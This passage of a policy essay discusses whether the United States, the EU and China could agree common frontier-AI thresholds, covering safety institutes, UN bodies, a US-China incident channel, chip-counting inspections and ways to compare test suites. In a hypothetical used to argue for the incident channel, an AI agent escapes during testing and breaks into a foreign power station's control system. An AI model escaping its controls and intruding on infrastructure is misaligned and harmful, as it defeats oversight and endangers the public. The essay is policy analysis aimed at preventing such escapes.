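Seven of the ten changes tighten the rules, but that count overstates the trend because only three of the seven are both new and binding. These are China's labels, California's law and the European bans, and none of them gives officials a general power to stop a dangerous frontier model before release. Of the other four, two are parts of the 2024 AI Act taking effect on schedule and two are voluntary.

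The pattern suggests that governments give way most readily on rules that burden many of their own companies, and add rules after incidents that voters or security officials cannot ignore. It is hard to reconcile with a general race to the bottom, in which Europe would have relaxed its duties on frontier AI and China its checks on chatbots.

A list of changes leaves out the rules that governments never proposed. If officials in Washington decided against compulsory testing because they feared China, or the Commission avoided a stricter threshold because it feared tariffs, the decision would not appear in any law. A rule's official dates also don't show how strictly anyone enforces it.

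A better test will come before December 2027. If the EU postpones the high-risk duties again after the missing standards are ready, late standards won't explain that delay.

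## Could the United States, Europe and China agree on common thresholds?

If the United States, the EU and China all required the same test, none would put its own developers at a disadvantage by doing so. They would first have to agree on a list of dangers, the level of capability at which obligations begin, a test that measures that level and a way to check one another's results. They are fairly close to agreeing on the list but have hardly begun to work on the other three.

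### Where the lists overlap

| Danger | United States (federal) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Classified threshold, voluntary testing | Developers of models with systemic risk must assess it | Named in the non-binding Governance Framework |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not part of the order's threshold | As above | As above |
| Loss of control | Voluntary practices for handling incidents | As above | As above |
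| Political content | No threshold, though CAISI has tested for Chinese propaganda | No general test of political loyalty | Central to the approval of chatbots |

All three governments worry about the first three dangers, but only the EU clearly requires developers to assess them. A treaty that only listed these dangers would change little in Europe, but the United States and China would need new binding rules.

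Political content is harder to reconcile. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology whose "content safety" category covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A model that refused every hacking request but spoke freely about Taiwan would lose marks on it. The simplest solution is to score each danger separately and negotiate only over those that everyone recognises. The academy already does something like this when it tests whether code-writing models will produce attack code.

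Agreeing on a level is difficult because none of the three has a number to propose. The American threshold is classified, the EU's code lets each developer set its own risk tiers, and China's pass rates apply to chatbots' answers. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of completing a 32-step attack on a simulated network within 100 million tokens. This could serve as a first draft because it reveals no real software flaw and involves no politics.

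### Institutes, the United Nations and a Chinese rival

Government testing institutes have the most practical experience of working together. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Shortly before the meeting, Belfield listed its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China was not on the list, although it had promised to set up its own institute.

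In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. None of these is a dangerous capability, so the exercise mainly gave the testers practice in comparing methods. Another exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, including their cyber abilities. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Measurement is a narrower purpose, but governments with different views on regulation can share it.

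In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. China can take part in the dialogue as a UN member, but the dialogue does not involve testing. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and neither body deals with military AI. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by an Indian defence adviser, groups the panel with other international efforts that supply "vocabulary without obligation".

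China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation aims to promote cooperation on open-source AI, narrow digital divides, and make AI safe and accessible everywhere. None of this requires a capability threshold, and an organisation that promotes open models may be reluctant to adopt one that would stop their release. It is easy to see why the organisation appeals to poorer countries, particularly after Washington's June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models. But Zweifel-Keegan doubts that a country gains much independence by building its economy on Chinese models instead.

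On 21 September 2026, twenty countries (21 or 22 in some reports) and the EU signed a declaration proposing something closer to a common threshold. The signatories were mostly middle-sized powers, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the declaration. According to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, it calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and consider an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

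The declaration also calls for compulsory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It does not call for a pause or a slowdown, as the Greek news site Enikos points out. Even so, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign. Without the United States and China, the signatories have little authority over the companies that train frontier models, except through the EU's AI Act and access to their own markets.

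### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that did not join the declaration, were already talking to each other. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. A few days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

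The official Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "AI incidents", while the American one refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. The difference is harmless as long as both terms cover the same events, but neither text defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

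Such a channel would be useful even if the governments agreed on nothing else. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and enters the control system of a Chinese power station. The Chinese government would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide within hours whether it was an attack. A call from American officials would help only if they already knew about the escape, so each government would need to make its own companies report such incidents quickly. In the United States, such reporting to the federal government is still voluntary.

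*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, set out a more ambitious agenda. The two sides would first discuss how to classify and grade risks, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. The account also quotes Jerry McNerney, the Californian state senator, who suggested that California could build trust with China before the federal government does. California could exchange test methods, but it could not commit the country to a threshold because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

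On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. According to TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent pour empêcher l'IA de prendre seule des*, neither government has explained how it would apply the principle or check that the other was applying it.

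"Involved" could mean that an officer studies a target for an hour, or that the officer presses a button two seconds after a machine recommends the target. The understanding is still worth having, but it sets no threshold for the models companies develop.

The AI dialogue was due to continue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The talks would then cover thresholds for the first time.

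### Who should set the terms

The American government accepts talks with China but rejects an international authority. At the UN Security Council in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any centralised international control of AI. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" the technology (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He has argued that such rules could hold America back in its race with China. This position still allows a bilateral agreement, since no outside body would enforce it.

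China wants the UN to be the main channel and calls for a "fair and equitable" system of governance, but it is still willing to talk to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In practice, it wants to help write the standards rather than just sign them. Xi has said that AI should stay "always under human control", which is very close to the wording of the September declaration. China did not sign that declaration, so similar wording is weak evidence that the two sides would accept the same obligations.

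Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies first secure a lead in powerful AI, then share the benefits with more and more countries until its rivals had more to gain from joining than from competing. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, put global cooperation third, after outside evaluators in the laboratories and coordination within the industry. It also described a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Two days after the essay appeared, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance.

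A practical advantage of Amodei's order is that allies already test models together and can share some classified material. But Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download, whatever the democracies decide. China would also have little reason to adopt a threshold that its competitors had written to suit their own models.

The history of rules for cyberspace supports including China early. According to The Indian Express, a UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. The next round of talks failed in 2017. The article concludes that norms by consensus need the main adversaries at the table, but that AI moves too fast for such a long process. It therefore recommends that the middle powers build a system now that the United States and China can join later.

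Wong and Fedasiuk warn that China gains influence from this kind of diplomacy whether or not it improves safety. Beijing made a major proposal on AI governance every year from 2023 to 2025 and presents itself to developing countries as a provider of public goods. If those countries adopt Chinese rules, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, and American companies will face extra costs and political demands. The commercial reasoning is sound, and the EU benefits from its own rules in a similar way. Wong and Fedasiuk still want Washington to take part in multilateral talks, because staying out would leave the drafting to China.

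### What could inspectors count?

Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN system, but he would leave the UN's role open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of it. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons by comparing each country's declared stock with the physical material they find. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb.

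For AI, Belfield proposes counting chips and data centres. In one respect this should be easier than tracking nuclear goods, because the supply chain is more concentrated. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. A country would also struggle to hide the largest training sites. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030, about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need 5 gigawatts of electricity and computing power equal to tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022.

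Today's thresholds are far lower. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, and less than three days to reach the EU's 10²⁵. It could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 23 hours. An inspector who visited once a month could confirm that the chips were still there, but not what they had been used for since the last visit.

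Belfield describes a remote check that could help detect undeclared training runs. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late response may mean the chip is busy with such a run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets. But the chips of a company with millions of customers are nearly always in use. The company would need further records to show that they were serving customers rather than training a new model, and reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart because the model also generates large amounts of text during training.

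The finished model is even harder to track. V3's parameters fit on a single large hard drive, and copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Counting chips also doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for computation or if developers could spread training across many sites.

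The nuclear comparison also has a political flaw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency on that model would have the least power in the two countries where inspections mattered most. If the two countries inspected each other, the arrangement would be more like an arms-control treaty, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

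Access to advanced chips could give China a reason to accept inspections. Belfield suggests allowing these chips only into countries with a certified system of regulation. The threat of exclusion means less to China because American export controls already restrict its access, but China might be interested in an offer to relax those controls in return for inspections. The United States would then have to give up part of what it regards as its main advantage.

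### Sharing a test without sharing its secrets

Governments could compare their tests without sharing them. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each write secret hacking tasks and run them on the same open-weight models. If three models score 10%, 20% and 40% on the American test and 25%, 50% and 100% on the Chinese one, an American threshold of 20% corresponds to a Chinese threshold of 50%. The comparison works only up to 40% on the American test, because stronger models would also score 100% on the Chinese one. To match an American threshold of 60%, the Chinese institute would first have to write harder tasks.

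Open models also make cheating easier to detect, because each side can run its own test on the other's published models. If an American model is closed, a Chinese institute would have to trust the company's reported score or get access to the model, and the company would fear that testers might learn how to copy it. A sealed computer could in principle hold both the model and the tasks and release only the result. But both governments would have to trust that computer, which would be hard because they suspect each other's hardware.

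Testers could at least prove that they had not changed the tasks afterwards. Before the test, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Once software companies had fixed the flaws that the tasks exploit, the testers could release the tasks, and the other side could check the fingerprint and repeat the test. This would work reasonably well for cyberattacks, because fixing the flaws makes most of the information harmless. Nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen in the same way, so the most sensitive biological tasks would have to stay secret.
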